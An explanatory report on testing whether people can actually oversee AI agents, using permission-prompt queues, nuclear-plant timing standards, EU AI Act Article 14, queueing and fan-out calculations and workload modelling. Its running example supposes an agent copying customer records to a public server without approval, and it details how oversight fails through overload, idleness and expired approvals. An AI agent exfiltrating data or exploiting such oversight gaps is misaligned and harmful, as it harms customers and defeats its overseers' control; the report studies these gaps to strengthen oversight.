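# Testing whether a person can actually perform an assigned AI oversight role

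## What an oversight role asks of a person, and what it means to test it

An oversight role is a job in which a person must notice, judge and if necessary stop or correct what an automated system does. Hospitals, benefit offices, recruiters and software companies assign such roles, and often the system is allowed to run only if somebody holds one. Assigning someone the role does not show that they can do the job, but a developer can test whether they can before the system goes into use.

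Suppose a software engineer supervises six AI agents, systems that carry out a task through a series of actions such as running commands or editing files. Before an agent runs a command that could do damage, it sends her a request for approval, called a permission prompt. As the overseer, she reads the command, works out what it would do, and approves or refuses it. If each agent sends a prompt every three minutes, she gets 120 an hour and has thirty seconds for each. Nearly all the commands are harmless, but one would delete a database that customers still use. Her employer can truthfully tell clients that a human approves every risky command, whether or not she could pick out the destructive command from the other 119.

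### Three forms of oversight

The engineer mostly approves actions before the agents take them. She may also monitor a live log of commands that need no approval, with a control that lets her intervene by halting any agent. At the end of the day, she may review the agents' changes.

The timing differs in each role. An agent that needs approval waits for it, so no harm begins until the overseer agrees, and the pressure on her comes from the queue of requests. A test of approval mainly has to measure her judgement, using the detection rate (the share of errors she catches) and the false alarm rate (the share of sound outputs she wrongly rejects). When she monitors, the agent keeps working while she thinks, so a test must also establish how much time she has between the first sign of a problem and the point when it is too late to intervene. Review afterwards cannot prevent the first harm, but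 it can reverse some actions and stop a fault from recurring.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, focuses on oversight while a system is running. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats this stage as potentially the most consequential because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers, for example, watch results over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system. But some faults, such as unequal treatment of two groups of applicants, show up only across many cases. An overseer who sees one application at a time will miss them however carefully she reads, and testing her alertness would not reveal that the role was badly designed.

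### Five steps, and what limits each

For an intervention to succeed, the overseer must notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, and the action must then take effect. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2007 report *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852) defines an "action" to include fetching equipment, travelling to the right place and checking for the desired effect. The time required is how long all five steps take together, and the time margin is the time available minus the time required.

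Suppose one of the six agents starts copying customer records to a public server, using a command that needs no approval. The only sign is a new line in the log.

The first step is limited by the engineer's attention, and the line scrolls past while she is reading another agent's prompt. She also can't rely on the system to alert her when something unusual happens. The EDPS lists this expectation among the flawed assumptions about oversight, because a system may fail to detect that a situation is beyond its capabilities, and even when it registers high uncertainty, it may have no way to pass control to a person.

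Once she has seen the line, she has to work out what the agent's task was, whether the server is public, and whether the copy could be a backup that somebody ordered. The limit at this step is mental workload, meaning how much of a person's mental capacity a task takes up. If she is already keeping track of five other agents, she will work this out slowly or get it wrong.

Deciding requires the same capacity, and also authority. The EDPS notes that overseers may hold back because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. Some overseers lack the power to act. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual adjusted school grades with an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower results than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

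Reaction time, here meaning the delay between the overseer's decision and her physical response, limits the fourth step. It is short if the stop control is on the screen and much longer if she must first find the right window and log in. The fifth step depends on the machinery, so training the overseer does not shorten it. The agent may finish its current command before it halts, and records that have already left the company stay outside it.

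Improving one step therefore does little for the others. A bigger stop button doesn't help someone who never saw the log line. An alarm helps her notice it, but frequent false alarms add to her workload and slow her understanding. A trial in which participants press a button whenever they hear a tone measures little besides reaction time, which may be the shortest part of the sequence.

### Too much to do, and too little

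If a proper judgement takes forty seconds, the 120 prompts that arrive each hour require eighty minutes of work. The engineer can let the queue grow, which leaves the agents idle and leads her manager to complain, or she can read less of each prompt. Gaube and colleagues point out that productivity targets can reward reading less, since quick acceptance counts as output.

Sending her fewer prompts would relieve the overload but create other problems. Suppose the company lets the agents run all but the most dangerous commands without her approval, and she now gets one request an hour. Her utilisation, the share of working time taken up by tasks that must be done, falls from more than 100% to about 1%. She now spends most of her time watching, and Gaube and colleagues describe people as poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring because they cannot sustain vigilance. Psychologists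 call the decline in detection over the course of a watch the vigilance decrement. She also no longer knows what each agent is doing, because she has approved almost nothing all morning, so when the dangerous request comes she has to work out the situation from scratch.

Overseers can thus miss the same command because they have too much to do or too little. Reducing the workload does not by itself make a role safe, and a busy half-hour trial will not show how the same person performs in the fourth hour of a quiet shift.

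### Feasible and reliable

NUREG-1852, a report on fire safety at nuclear plants, deals with a problem that resembles AI oversight. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, US rules required plants to protect duplicate safety equipment with fire barriers, or to separate it by distance and add detectors and automatic fire suppression. Some plants instead relied on operators to work the equipment by hand if a fire broke out, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission needed a way to judge whether a person could stand in for a physical safeguard.

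Its answer distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if a demonstration shows that people can complete it within the time available, and one success in three attempts is enough. An action is reliable if different crews can repeat it with a high success rate under somewhat varying conditions. Reliability is the stricter standard, and many feasible actions don't meet it.

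The runaway copy shows the gap between a feasible role and a reliable one. Suppose the engineer has 90 seconds to halt the agent before the first customer's complete records are outside the company. The developer runs a trial on a quiet morning with its most experienced engineer, who knows that something is about to go wrong. She halts the agent after 55 seconds, so the intervention is feasible. The developer then tests ten engineers four times each, at different points in a shift, with no advance warning and with the other five agents sending prompts. They stop the copy in time in 22 of the 40 runs. The stop control and the time limit haven't changed, so the role is still feasible, but it is plainly not reliable. If the developer had run only the first trial, it would have approved the role.

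The Commission gives three reasons why a successful demonstration can mislead. The time available varies from fire to fire. Demonstrations leave out smoke, noise, locked doors and stiff handwheels. People also differ in strength, memory and how they respond to pressure. Plants must therefore show that there is enough extra time to allow for these differences. For the engineer, the equivalents would be a slow connection, an unfamiliar command, or a new version of the agent that works twice as fast.

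The definition of reliable doesn't specify what counts as a "high" success rate, so a developer who borrows these terms has to choose a figure, and should do so before the test. This figure is the acceptance criterion, the result that the role must reach to be approved. The developer should also keep in mind that a plant fire is easy to notice. For some of the actions in NUREG-1852, the fire alone is reason enough for plant operators to begin, with no further diagnosis. The engineer first has to discover that there is a problem, which makes her task harder than theirs from the start.

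### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems for uses it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery. Software development is not among them, so the engineer's employer may have no obligations under these rules, while a company that sells a CV-sorting tool does.

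Article 14, whose text Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) reprint in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, obliges providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

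- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and deal with anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

For remote biometric identification, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, have their own duty to give the oversight role to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (*Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, 2024, Springlex's copy of the official text).

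As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act on 8 July, cites delayed technical standards among the reasons for the change. Under the new timetable, given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*, the duty begins on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) describes the core requirements as unchanged.

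The missing standards matter because a company that follows a harmonised standard (one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal) is legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). They have since completed one harmonised standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest.

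DIN, the German standards body, published the draft standard on human oversight as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. The clause headings DIN lists include "Reaction timeframe", "Overload and conflict", "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" and "Testing for automation bias". If these clauses remain in the final version, providers will have to address questions about time and workload that Article 14 leaves open. Until the harmonised standards are ready, the Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), offers practical recommendations.

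Article 14 sets no measure of success. It does not specify a detection rate, a response time or a limit on how many systems one person may oversee, and it does not require anyone to test the arrangement with real overseers. Its central verb is "enabled", so a provider can argue that it has enabled people to catch errors without showing that anybody catches them. The duty concerning automation bias is weaker still, because it requires only awareness, and a person can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) expect this requirement to be difficult to enforce, and argue that its focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The EDPS sets a more demanding standard, counting oversight as effective only when the human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

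### Checklists or empirical tests

Langer and colleagues describe a range of ways to check compliance, from checklists to empirical tests.

A checklist turns the legal text into items for an auditor, such as whether the overseer has learned about the tendency to overtrust AI, whether she has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. Auditors already work this way in other fields, and it costs little. But the list could grow indefinitely, with items on the overseer's skills, the maximum length of a shift, and so on. More seriously, the items describe the conditions for oversight and not the result. All ten engineers in the example above could tick every box and together still let 18 of the 40 copies through.

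In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect faulty outputs, and whether they intervene and override decisions when they should. The researchers can plant known faults, called seeded errors, so that they know how many there were to find. This gives direct evidence of performance, but it is expensive. Langer and colleagues expect it to need specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and often several studies before anyone can draw a firm conclusion. Results from one setting may not hold in another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat a test after a software update or a change of staff, which is a serious problem when developers replace their models every few months.

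Some errors are also hard to test for because people disagree about what counts as an error. Deleting the wrong database is clearly an error, but whether a ranking of job applicants is unfair depends on the definition of fairness, and no system can satisfy every definition at once. Testers cannot calculate a detection rate unless people agree on which cases are errors.

Langer and colleagues favour some combination of the two methods, and suggest as one possibility an empirical test where a checklist gives unclear results. Under that rule, nobody would test a role that clearly passes its checklist but fails in practice, which is the dangerous case. The checklist works better as a first filter, because an experiment is a waste of money if there is no stop control or the overseer has no authority to use it. Roles that pass still need testing, with more effort where the possible harm is greater.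 Langer and colleagues give a further reason to fix the acceptance criterion in advance: in hindsight, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement as the best one possible.

A full trial with real overseers gives the most direct evidence, but it is seldom the cheapest way to start. A calculation can show whether the five steps fit into the time available, and a computer model can estimate what happens when one person oversees twelve agents instead of six. Measurements of mental workload indicate how much capacity the overseer has left. Decades of laboratory experiments have tested whether people notice rare faults late in a long watch, and driving research has timed how long people take to regain control from an automated system. Newer experiments count how many errors people catch in the decisions and commands of AI systems. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine rehearse whole tasks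 before approval to check whether the intended users can do them under realistic conditions. Records, interviews and accident investigations then show whether a role that seemed workable when planned also works in daily use.

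## Calculating whether there is enough time

Before recruiting anyone for a trial, a developer can calculate whether an oversight role fits into the time available. The calculation needs only a few measured or estimated durations, and it can be enough to reject a role. For a single emergency, such as the agent copying customer records to a public server, the developer compares the time available with the time required to respond. For a steady stream of permission prompts, the developer calculates how much of each hour the engineer would spend answering them and how long each prompt would wait for an answer.

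### A timeline for one emergency

NUREG-1852, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report on fires at nuclear plants, explains how to compare the time available in an emergency with the time needed. It starts with the time available. Because fires differ, plant engineers have to justify their estimate. They can assume the worst, for example that the fire disables everything in the room at once and the detectors respond late, or they can model particular fires and allow for variation in how quickly each one spreads.

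The plant then times a demonstration. The clock starts when someone or something detects the fire, runs while the crew works out where it is and what to do, and stops when they confirm that the action worked. To avoid underestimating the time needed, the rules require the plant to pick a crew at random instead of the most recently trained one, leave tools where they normally are, and not loosen a valve that is usually stiff. Staff who might be at the far end of the site start from there.

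If a crew demonstrates the action in less than the time available, the action is feasible. To count the action as reliable, the plant must also allow time for the conditions, equipment trouble and differences between people that one demonstration does not capture, and for the crew to notice and correct its own mistakes.

The NRC searched for data on how much extra time is enough and found none it could use, so in 2004 it asked six specialists in fields such as fire risk, plant operations and human factors. In one exercise, a fire threatened a plant's cooling-water system. Two operators had to report to the control room, walk to separate rooms, pull breakers and close a valve, all while keeping in radio contact. The panel used 24 minutes as the demonstrated time, and each expert estimated how long the job would take in a real fire. Their totals ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. They disagreed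 most about closing the valve, which took 4 minutes in the demonstration and 5 to 14 minutes in their estimates.

In a harder version, the fire had already shut three other valves. The demonstrated time was 32 minutes, and the panel added a total of 11 to 27 minutes. The experts settled on requiring at least twice the demonstrated time, so a job that takes 15 minutes in a demonstration needs at least 30 minutes available.

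Six people set the factor by judgement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns against treating it as a fixed rule, and notes that a panel seeking consensus can lose minority views or follow a dominant member. The nuclear industry objected to a single margin, and the NRC left plants free to justify their own. In its replies to the industry's comments, the NRC explains that the more a demonstration or analysis leaves out, the more extra time the plant must add.

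The same test applies to the software engineer. She had 90 seconds to halt the agent and took 55 in the quiet morning trial, leaving a margin of 35 seconds. But doubling her time gives 110 seconds, which exceeds the limit. The developer would have had reason to doubt the role before it tested the other engineers.

### Assumptions that create time

This calculation is only as accurate as its two inputs, and a company that wants a role approved has a motive to choose favorable values for both. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes two plants that did this.

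At Prairie Island in Minnesota, tests showed that an emergency water line could not supply the required flow after an earthquake. The plant decided that operators would shut off non-essential cooling loads by hand. It assumed they would have time to do this because an intake canal would remain usable for at least an hour after the earthquake, although the canal was not designed to withstand one. The NRC took enforcement action. A developer would make the same mistake if it counted on a slow network connection to delay the copying of customer records when nobody had committed to keeping the connection slow.

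The error at the Salem plant in New Jersey was in the time required. After a small pipe break, operators had to switch the emergency cooling system from a storage tank to recirculated water, and a new procedure was based on their having 11.3 minutes to do it. The hardest case was a valve failing to close automatically. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the crews' timed trials left out the extra steps it would require. The analysis also made no allowance for operators' errors. The NRC found that the plant lacked adequate evidence for the reduced time.

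### When to leave no role for a person

Some actions should not depend on a person, and nuclear designers have a standard to help identify them, ANSI/ANS-58.8, which the American Nuclear Society first published in 1984. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* explains that the first edition gave simple timing requirements for the early design of a plant. Designers used them to decide whether an operator could start a safety system or it had to start automatically.

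The standard sets minimum intervals for operator action. If a design leaves the operator at least the specified time, designers may count on the operator's action in the safety analysis. If it doesn't, they must automate the action or change the plant to allow more time. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec reproduces a caution from an earlier edition that these minimums are for design, not for determining how long operators actually take.

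The NRC also quotes a rule from the 1984 edition that allows an operator to perform a safety action only if one error in one manipulation would not take the plant beyond its design requirements. The engineer's approval of the database deletion would fail this test however much time she had, because a single mistaken click destroys the data. To meet the rule, the developer would have to block the command, keep a recoverable copy or require a second approval.

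The case for automation depends partly on error rates. When the NRC considered a general time criterion in 1982, its analysts assumed that automatic safety controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail once in 100 during the stressful early period of an accident and once in 1,000 later. The NRC's *Item B-17* describes the uncertainties in these figures as very large. The agency closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements, relying on better training, emergency procedures and plant-by-plant risk studies.

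Reviewers also questioned the intervals in the standard. In 1995 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety advised against using the 1994 edition to settle the matter, because its technical basis was not available for review. The staff who prepared the fire guidance later judged the data too limited and too broad to apply to their problem. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate and track time limits for manual actions. An AI developer can borrow the standard's order of decisions (first whether a person may hold the role, then whether they can do it), but the developer has no comparable table of minimum times.

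### How full the hour is

Most of the engineer's work is not an emergency. Suppose each agent now sends her 12 requests an hour, and a proper review takes 45 seconds on average. Her utilisation is

utilisation = requests per hour × seconds per review ÷ 3,600

With eight agents, she receives 96 requests an hour, which need 72 minutes of review. Her utilisation is 1.2, so the role is impossible. Even if she never pauses, she can complete only 80 reviews an hour, and the backlog grows by 16 requests an hour. With five agents her utilisation is 0.75, and with three it is 0.45.

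The 45-second figure has to be measured. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) offers no universal threshold for review time, and recommends recording how long reviewers take to obtain the evidence they need and where they stop checking. The calculation must also include the engineer's other duties. If she spends ten minutes of each hour reading the live log, five agents bring her utilisation to 0.92.

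Tasks should not be planned to fill all the available time (a ratio of 1.0), and two fields have settled on lower limits. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, has estimated how many aircraft a controller can handle by adding up the time the controller's tasks take. It considers a controller overloaded when tasks fill 70% of an hour, or 42 minutes. The remaining time is for recovery and for work not included in the estimate. Aircraft designers use task-timeline analysis, which lists everything a crew must do in each stretch of a flight and divides the time required by the time available. A common limit is 80%, which Parks and Boucek discussed in *Workload Prediction, Diagnosis, and Continuing Challenges* (1989).

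These limits come more from professional practice than from any derivation, though they have some experimental support. In Cummings and Guerlain's *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), people redirected simulated missiles in flight, and their performance fell when they were busy more than about 70% of the time. None of this work involved reading an AI agent's commands. A developer can reasonably use 70% as the level at which to examine a role more closely, but a level of 65% does not show that a person can perform the role.

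An hourly average also hides peaks. If half of the 60 requests from five agents arrive within the same 15 minutes, they need 22.5 minutes of review, so utilisation for that period is 1.5.

### How long a request waits

A limit below 100% makes sense because requests arrive unevenly. Two agents may send requests at the same moment, and then none may arrive for several minutes. The engineer can't use those idle minutes to handle requests that haven't arrived yet.

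Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the size of the effect. The simplest model has one reviewer who takes requests in order of arrival. Requests arrive at random, independently of one another and at a constant average rate. Review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are very long. Write *S* for the mean review time, *ρ* for utilisation and *D* for the deadline. As long as *ρ* is below 1,

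mean time to an answer = *S* ÷ (1 − *ρ*)

share of answers later than *D* = e^(−*D*(1 − *ρ*) ÷ *S*)

The time to an answer includes the wait and the review. Suppose the engineer must answer within five minutes, so *D* is 300 seconds, and *S* is 45 seconds.

| Agents | Requests per hour | Utilisation | Mean time to an answer | Answers later than 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 0.45 | 82 seconds | 2.6% |
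| 4 | 48 | 0.60 | 113 seconds | 6.9% |
| 5 | 60 | 0.75 | 180 seconds | 19% |
| 6 | 72 | 0.90 | 450 seconds | 51% |
| 8 | 96 | 1.20 | grows without limit | nearly all, eventually |

With five agents, the engineer has a quarter of her time free but still answers about 11 requests late every hour. With three, she answers about one late every hour. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the agent does when an answer is late. If it waits, the company loses some work, but if the request expires and the agent proceeds, it takes an action that nobody approved.

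The result depends heavily on how much review times vary. For other distributions of review times, the mean wait before a review begins is *ρS*(1 + *c*²) ÷ (2(1 − *ρ*)), where *c* is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. If every review took exactly 45 seconds, the mean time to an answer with five agents would fall from 180 seconds to 113. If the average review still took 45 seconds but a few difficult commands raised the standard deviation to twice the mean, the mean time to an answer would rise to 383 seconds, which is past the deadline. A developer therefore needs the full distribution of review times from a pilot.

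The table can overstate or understate delays because its assumption about arrivals may not hold. The formula applies when agents keep working and sending requests while earlier ones wait. With five agents, an average of three requests are outstanding. If each agent instead stops until it gets an answer, no more than five requests can be outstanding, so delays are shorter, but agents sit idle. Agents that share a codebase or a server can run into the same fault together, so their requests arrive in a burst and delays are longer.

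### Fan-out

Robotics researchers faced the question of how many machines one person can serve well before AI agents existed, and they call the answer fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), based it on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to attend to it. Then

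fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

In the example, each agent needs attention once every 300 seconds. The review takes 45 of those seconds, so the agent's neglect time is 255 seconds. The fan-out is 300 ÷ 45, or about 6.7, which suggests that the engineer can supervise six agents, but the table shows that about half of her answers are late when she does.

The two results differ because the basic formula ignores waiting. It gives the number of agents at which utilisation reaches exactly 1, and a person can serve that many only if they ask for attention in perfect rotation. Cummings, Nehme and colleagues, in *Predicting Operator Capacity for Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2007), added waiting time to the interaction time:

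fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time includes time in the queue and the time before the operator notices that an agent needs attention. The formula is slightly circular, because the wait depends on the number of agents. The queueing times for three agents give a fan-out of 4.1, so three is within capacity. The times for four agents give 3.3, so four is too many. Including queueing time cuts the estimate from six agents to three, even before the delay in noticing is added.

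### The machine's share of the time

The time required includes the delay between the person's action and its effect, which can be substantial for AI systems. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That figure doesn't include the time someone needs to notice a problem and decide to give the order.

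If the engineer's stop control took that long, it would use up 35 of her 90 seconds, leaving her 55 seconds to notice the log line, understand it, decide and press the button. In the trial on the quiet morning, the developer's most experienced engineer needed 55 seconds, so she would have had no margin. If the developer had stopped the clock when she pressed the button instead of when the copying ceased, it would have recorded a margin of 35 seconds.

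The same delay affects the queue if the agents act first and the engineer's refusal has to halt them. If the harm occurs five minutes after a request arrives and halting the agents takes 35 seconds, she must answer within 265 seconds. The delay raises the share of late answers from 19% to 23% with five agents, and from 2.6% to 3.9% with three.

Developers can often shorten the delay between a halt order and the agent's last effect more easily than they can speed up a person. They can also measure this delay without participants, by issuing halt orders at different points in an agent's work and recording when the last effect occurs. The calculation should use the longest delay measured. If an overseer has less than a minute in total, this delay may determine whether anyone can perform the role, much as drivers' measured takeover times do for automated cars.

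### How many cases the AI system sends

The calculation so far uses a fixed rate of 12 requests per agent per hour. In practice the rate depends on the AI system, and two systems that are equally good at a task can create very different amounts of work for the overseer.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit the agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated how confident it was. A simple rule then accepted answers above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to a person. The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and checked the result on the other half. They calculated reliability as

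reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × success rate of review

GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the first half correctly without help, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To meet a 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a person, and Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, so fewer correct answers went to review. If a hospital ran 1,000 audits and each review took ten minutes, reviewers would need about 65 hours with GPT-5.4 and 49 with Sonnet 5.

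Coarse confidence scores can require even more human review. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five distinct values, so every threshold either accepted too many errors to meet the target or sent every case to a person. When the target was raised to 85%, every system needed a person to review more than 90% of its cases.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that these percentages have to be converted into numbers of cases before they can inform staffing. A developer multiplies the review rate by the expected volume of work, puts the result into the utilisation formula, and repeats the calculation whenever it changes the model or the threshold. It should also time reviews on the cases that the system escalates. Chatrath and colleagues note that these may be harder than average, in which case timing a random sample would underestimate the review time.

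The study had no human reviewers. The researchers instead assumed that reviews succeed 90% of the time, so no rule could be more than 90% reliable. They also calculated the lowest review success rate at which each system would still meet the 76% target, which was 68% for Sonnet 5 and 81% for GPT-5.4. Developers can use these thresholds as acceptance criteria when they test real overseers.

### What arithmetic can rule out

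A calculation can be enough to reject a role with some confidence. No training or screen design will let one engineer give 96 proper reviews of 45 seconds each in an hour. An overseer can't prevent harm that is complete before the stop control takes effect. Running a trial of such roles would waste money, and the developer should instead reduce the number of agents, lengthen the time available or automate the safeguard.

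Passing this calculation is less conclusive than failing it, because the calculation doesn't measure how well the person does the work. The queue formula gives the same result for an engineer who reads every command and for one who looks at the screen for 45 seconds without paying attention. With three agents, she could approve every destructive command she receives and still answer 97% of requests on time.

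The review time can also change. If the engineer cuts her reviews to 30 seconds, the utilisation of the impossible role with eight agents falls to 0.8. The calculation gives the same result whether she has learned to recognise harmless commands quickly or has stopped checking what commands delete.

An overseer monitoring a log may also miss a line and never respond, so averaging the response times of only the people who noticed it leaves out the failures that matter most. Many overseers of AI agents would have only seconds to respond. Even for plant fires, where the cue is hard to miss, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission doubts that its all-or-nothing comparison can always settle cases in which the task is complicated and people have tens of minutes at most.

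## Simulating the overseer on a computer

Human performance modelling uses software to predict how long a task will take people, how heavy their workload will be and how often they will make mistakes. A developer can use it to try out an oversight role before the screens are built. It can also simulate situations that average task times don't capture, such as an engineer having to read a permission prompt while an alarm sounds and the log keeps scrolling. The methods come mostly from the military, office computing and nuclear power, and their predictions have a mixed record when compared with real people's performance.

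### Adding up the load

The US Army's IMPRINT (Improved Performance Research Integration Tool) models a job as a network of tasks. Mitchell (2000), in *Mental Workload and ARL Workload Modeling Tools*, explains how to build a model. The designer breaks a mission into tasks, sets their order, assigns each one to a person and estimates how long it takes. Because people's times vary, the designer can enter a spread of times for each task, and the software draws a new time from it on every run.

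The designer also scores each task for its demands on vision, hearing, thought and movement, using scales that go up to 7. Noticing that an image has appeared scores 1.0 for vision, reading scores 5.9, and continuous monitoring scores 7.0. When tasks overlap, the software adds their scores, so if the engineer reads a command while she monitors the log, her visual load is 12.9. The software then graphs load over time, and the peaks show the designer which tasks to automate, simplify or give to somebody else.

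In this basic version, the simulated engineer finishes every task on schedule, even when her score shows she is overloaded. An advanced version adds penalties when tasks compete for the same capacity, as when she has to look at two screens at once. It also lets the designer set a threshold above which she copes differently, for example by passing a task to a colleague. Mitchell uses 40 as an example, but the software accepts any number above zero, so whether a simulation shows an overload depends partly on the threshold the designer chose.

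The scores should be interpreted with care. The Army developed the original scales for a helicopter, and experts revised some values when the Army adapted the tool to armoured vehicles. The original scale gives a complex judgement 6.8 for thought, whether the engineer is judging a one-line deletion or a 400-line script.

Tests of IMPRINT support its predictions of workload more than its predictions of performance. *Validation of a Task Network Human Performance Model of Driving* compared a model with people who did a listening task while driving in a simulator. The model predicted changes in mental workload well, but the experiment did not show the predicted effects on driving. How often the distraction occurred mattered more than how demanding it was. Charles Rowan also reports that workload measures correlated with IMPRINT's predictions for adaptive automation, which takes over or hands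 back tasks as conditions change.

Some models have weaker validation. The Army used IMPRINT to recommend that combat vehicles have a dedicated driver, and *Validation of improved research integration tool (IMPRINT) driving model for workload analysis* validated the driving model through a literature review. A developer could reasonably use IMPRINT to find the busiest ten minutes of a shift, but it would be a mistake to infer a detection rate from the same output.

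### Modelling thought and movement

GOMS (goals, operators, methods and selection rules) works at a finer scale. "Operators" here are elementary actions, such as pressing a key, not people. The analyst lists the actions a person needs to reach a goal and adds up their durations. The simplest form, the keystroke-level model that Card, Moran and Newell published in 1980, assigns 1.35 seconds to a pause to prepare, 0.4 to moving a hand to the mouse, 1.1 to pointing and 0.2 to clicking.

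If the stop control is already on the engineer's screen, the model predicts she can press it in 3.05 seconds. If she must first select another window, a second pause, point and click bring the total to 5.7 seconds. Card, Moran and Newell reported a typical prediction error of about 21%, which is accurate enough to compare two screen layouts. But the model assumes a practised user who already knows what to do. The 1.35 seconds allowed for each pause covers the hesitation before a familiar action and doesn't include the time she needs to work out whether a server is public.

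Even the times for routine actions don't carry over reliably from one interface to another. Ulrich and Boring (2018), in *Expanding GOMS-HRA from Analog to Digital Human-Machine Interfaces*, timed reactor operators starting up a turbine at two similar plants, one with traditional controls and one with a digital interface. They sorted 432 observations into elements such as checking a reading or making a decision. The digital group took longer overall, although decision times did not differ significantly. This may be partly because those operators had only a short training session on the new system. The list of elements also had no entry for moving between screens, which took about 30 seconds on average where the procedure explicitly called for it. An AI developer who borrowed times from an older review tool could likewise leave out steps that the new tool requires.

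ACT-R, a computer model of the mind developed by John Anderson and colleagues, also simulates some of the thinking. The modeller supplies the knowledge a person needs, written as facts and if-then rules. The program then perceives a simulated display, retrieves facts from memory, applies one rule at a time and responds, with each operation taking a set or calculated time. It produces a trace of what the simulated person looked at, recalled and did, including errors caused by failing to retrieve a fact. To simulate the engineer, somebody would have to write rules for recognising a dangerous command, and those rules would largely determine whether the simulated engineer caught it.

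*A Cognitive Model for Guiding Automation* fits an ACT-R model to eight people doing a mock surveillance task. They searched displays, listened to audio chatter and watched for signals. The task had an easy and a difficult version, each lasting 30 minutes. The task is much closer to oversight than typing is, but the group was small and the sessions were short.

### One person and many machines

Discrete-event simulation models the operator in less detail and the queue of requests in more. The modeller specifies how often each machine needs attention, how long each kind of request takes and which request the operator handles first. The program keeps a list of upcoming events and jumps from one to the next, recording how long each request waited.

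Suppose three agents send the engineer requests at 0, 20 and 35 seconds, and each request takes her 45 seconds to answer. The last one is a destructive command that will run unless she refuses it within a minute. If she answers in order of arrival, she decides on it at 135 seconds, 40 seconds too late. If the screen moves risky commands to the front of the queue, she decides at 90 seconds, with five seconds to spare. Her utilisation is the same in both cases. A simulation repeats this over thousands of random sequences, and it can include bursts of requests or agents that stop while they wait, which the simple queueing formulas leave out.

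Cummings, Nehme and colleagues, who added waiting time to the fan-out formula, also simulated one operator supervising several uncrewed vehicles. The simulated operator handles one event at a time, and how quickly she notices that a vehicle needs her depends on how busy she is. She takes longest when she is very busy or has very little to do, so adding vehicles can at first speed up her responses and later slow them down. This is probably the most useful simulation design for AI oversight because it represents both overload and idleness. However, the relationship between how busy she is and how quickly she notices has to be measured in experiments with people, and results from vehicle operators may not apply to someone who reads code.

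### Estimating the chance of an error

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely a person is to fail at a given task under given conditions. Nuclear engineers use it to include human mistakes in the same risk calculations as failed pumps and valves.

*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) describes how to apply THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, an early and influential method. The analyst visits the plant, talks through the procedure with staff and breaks it into separate actions. A tree diagram shows what follows if each action succeeds or fails. The analyst looks up an error probability for each action in a handbook, then adjusts it for conditions such as stress, for the chance that somebody catches the mistake, and for dependence, meaning that one failure can make the next more likely.

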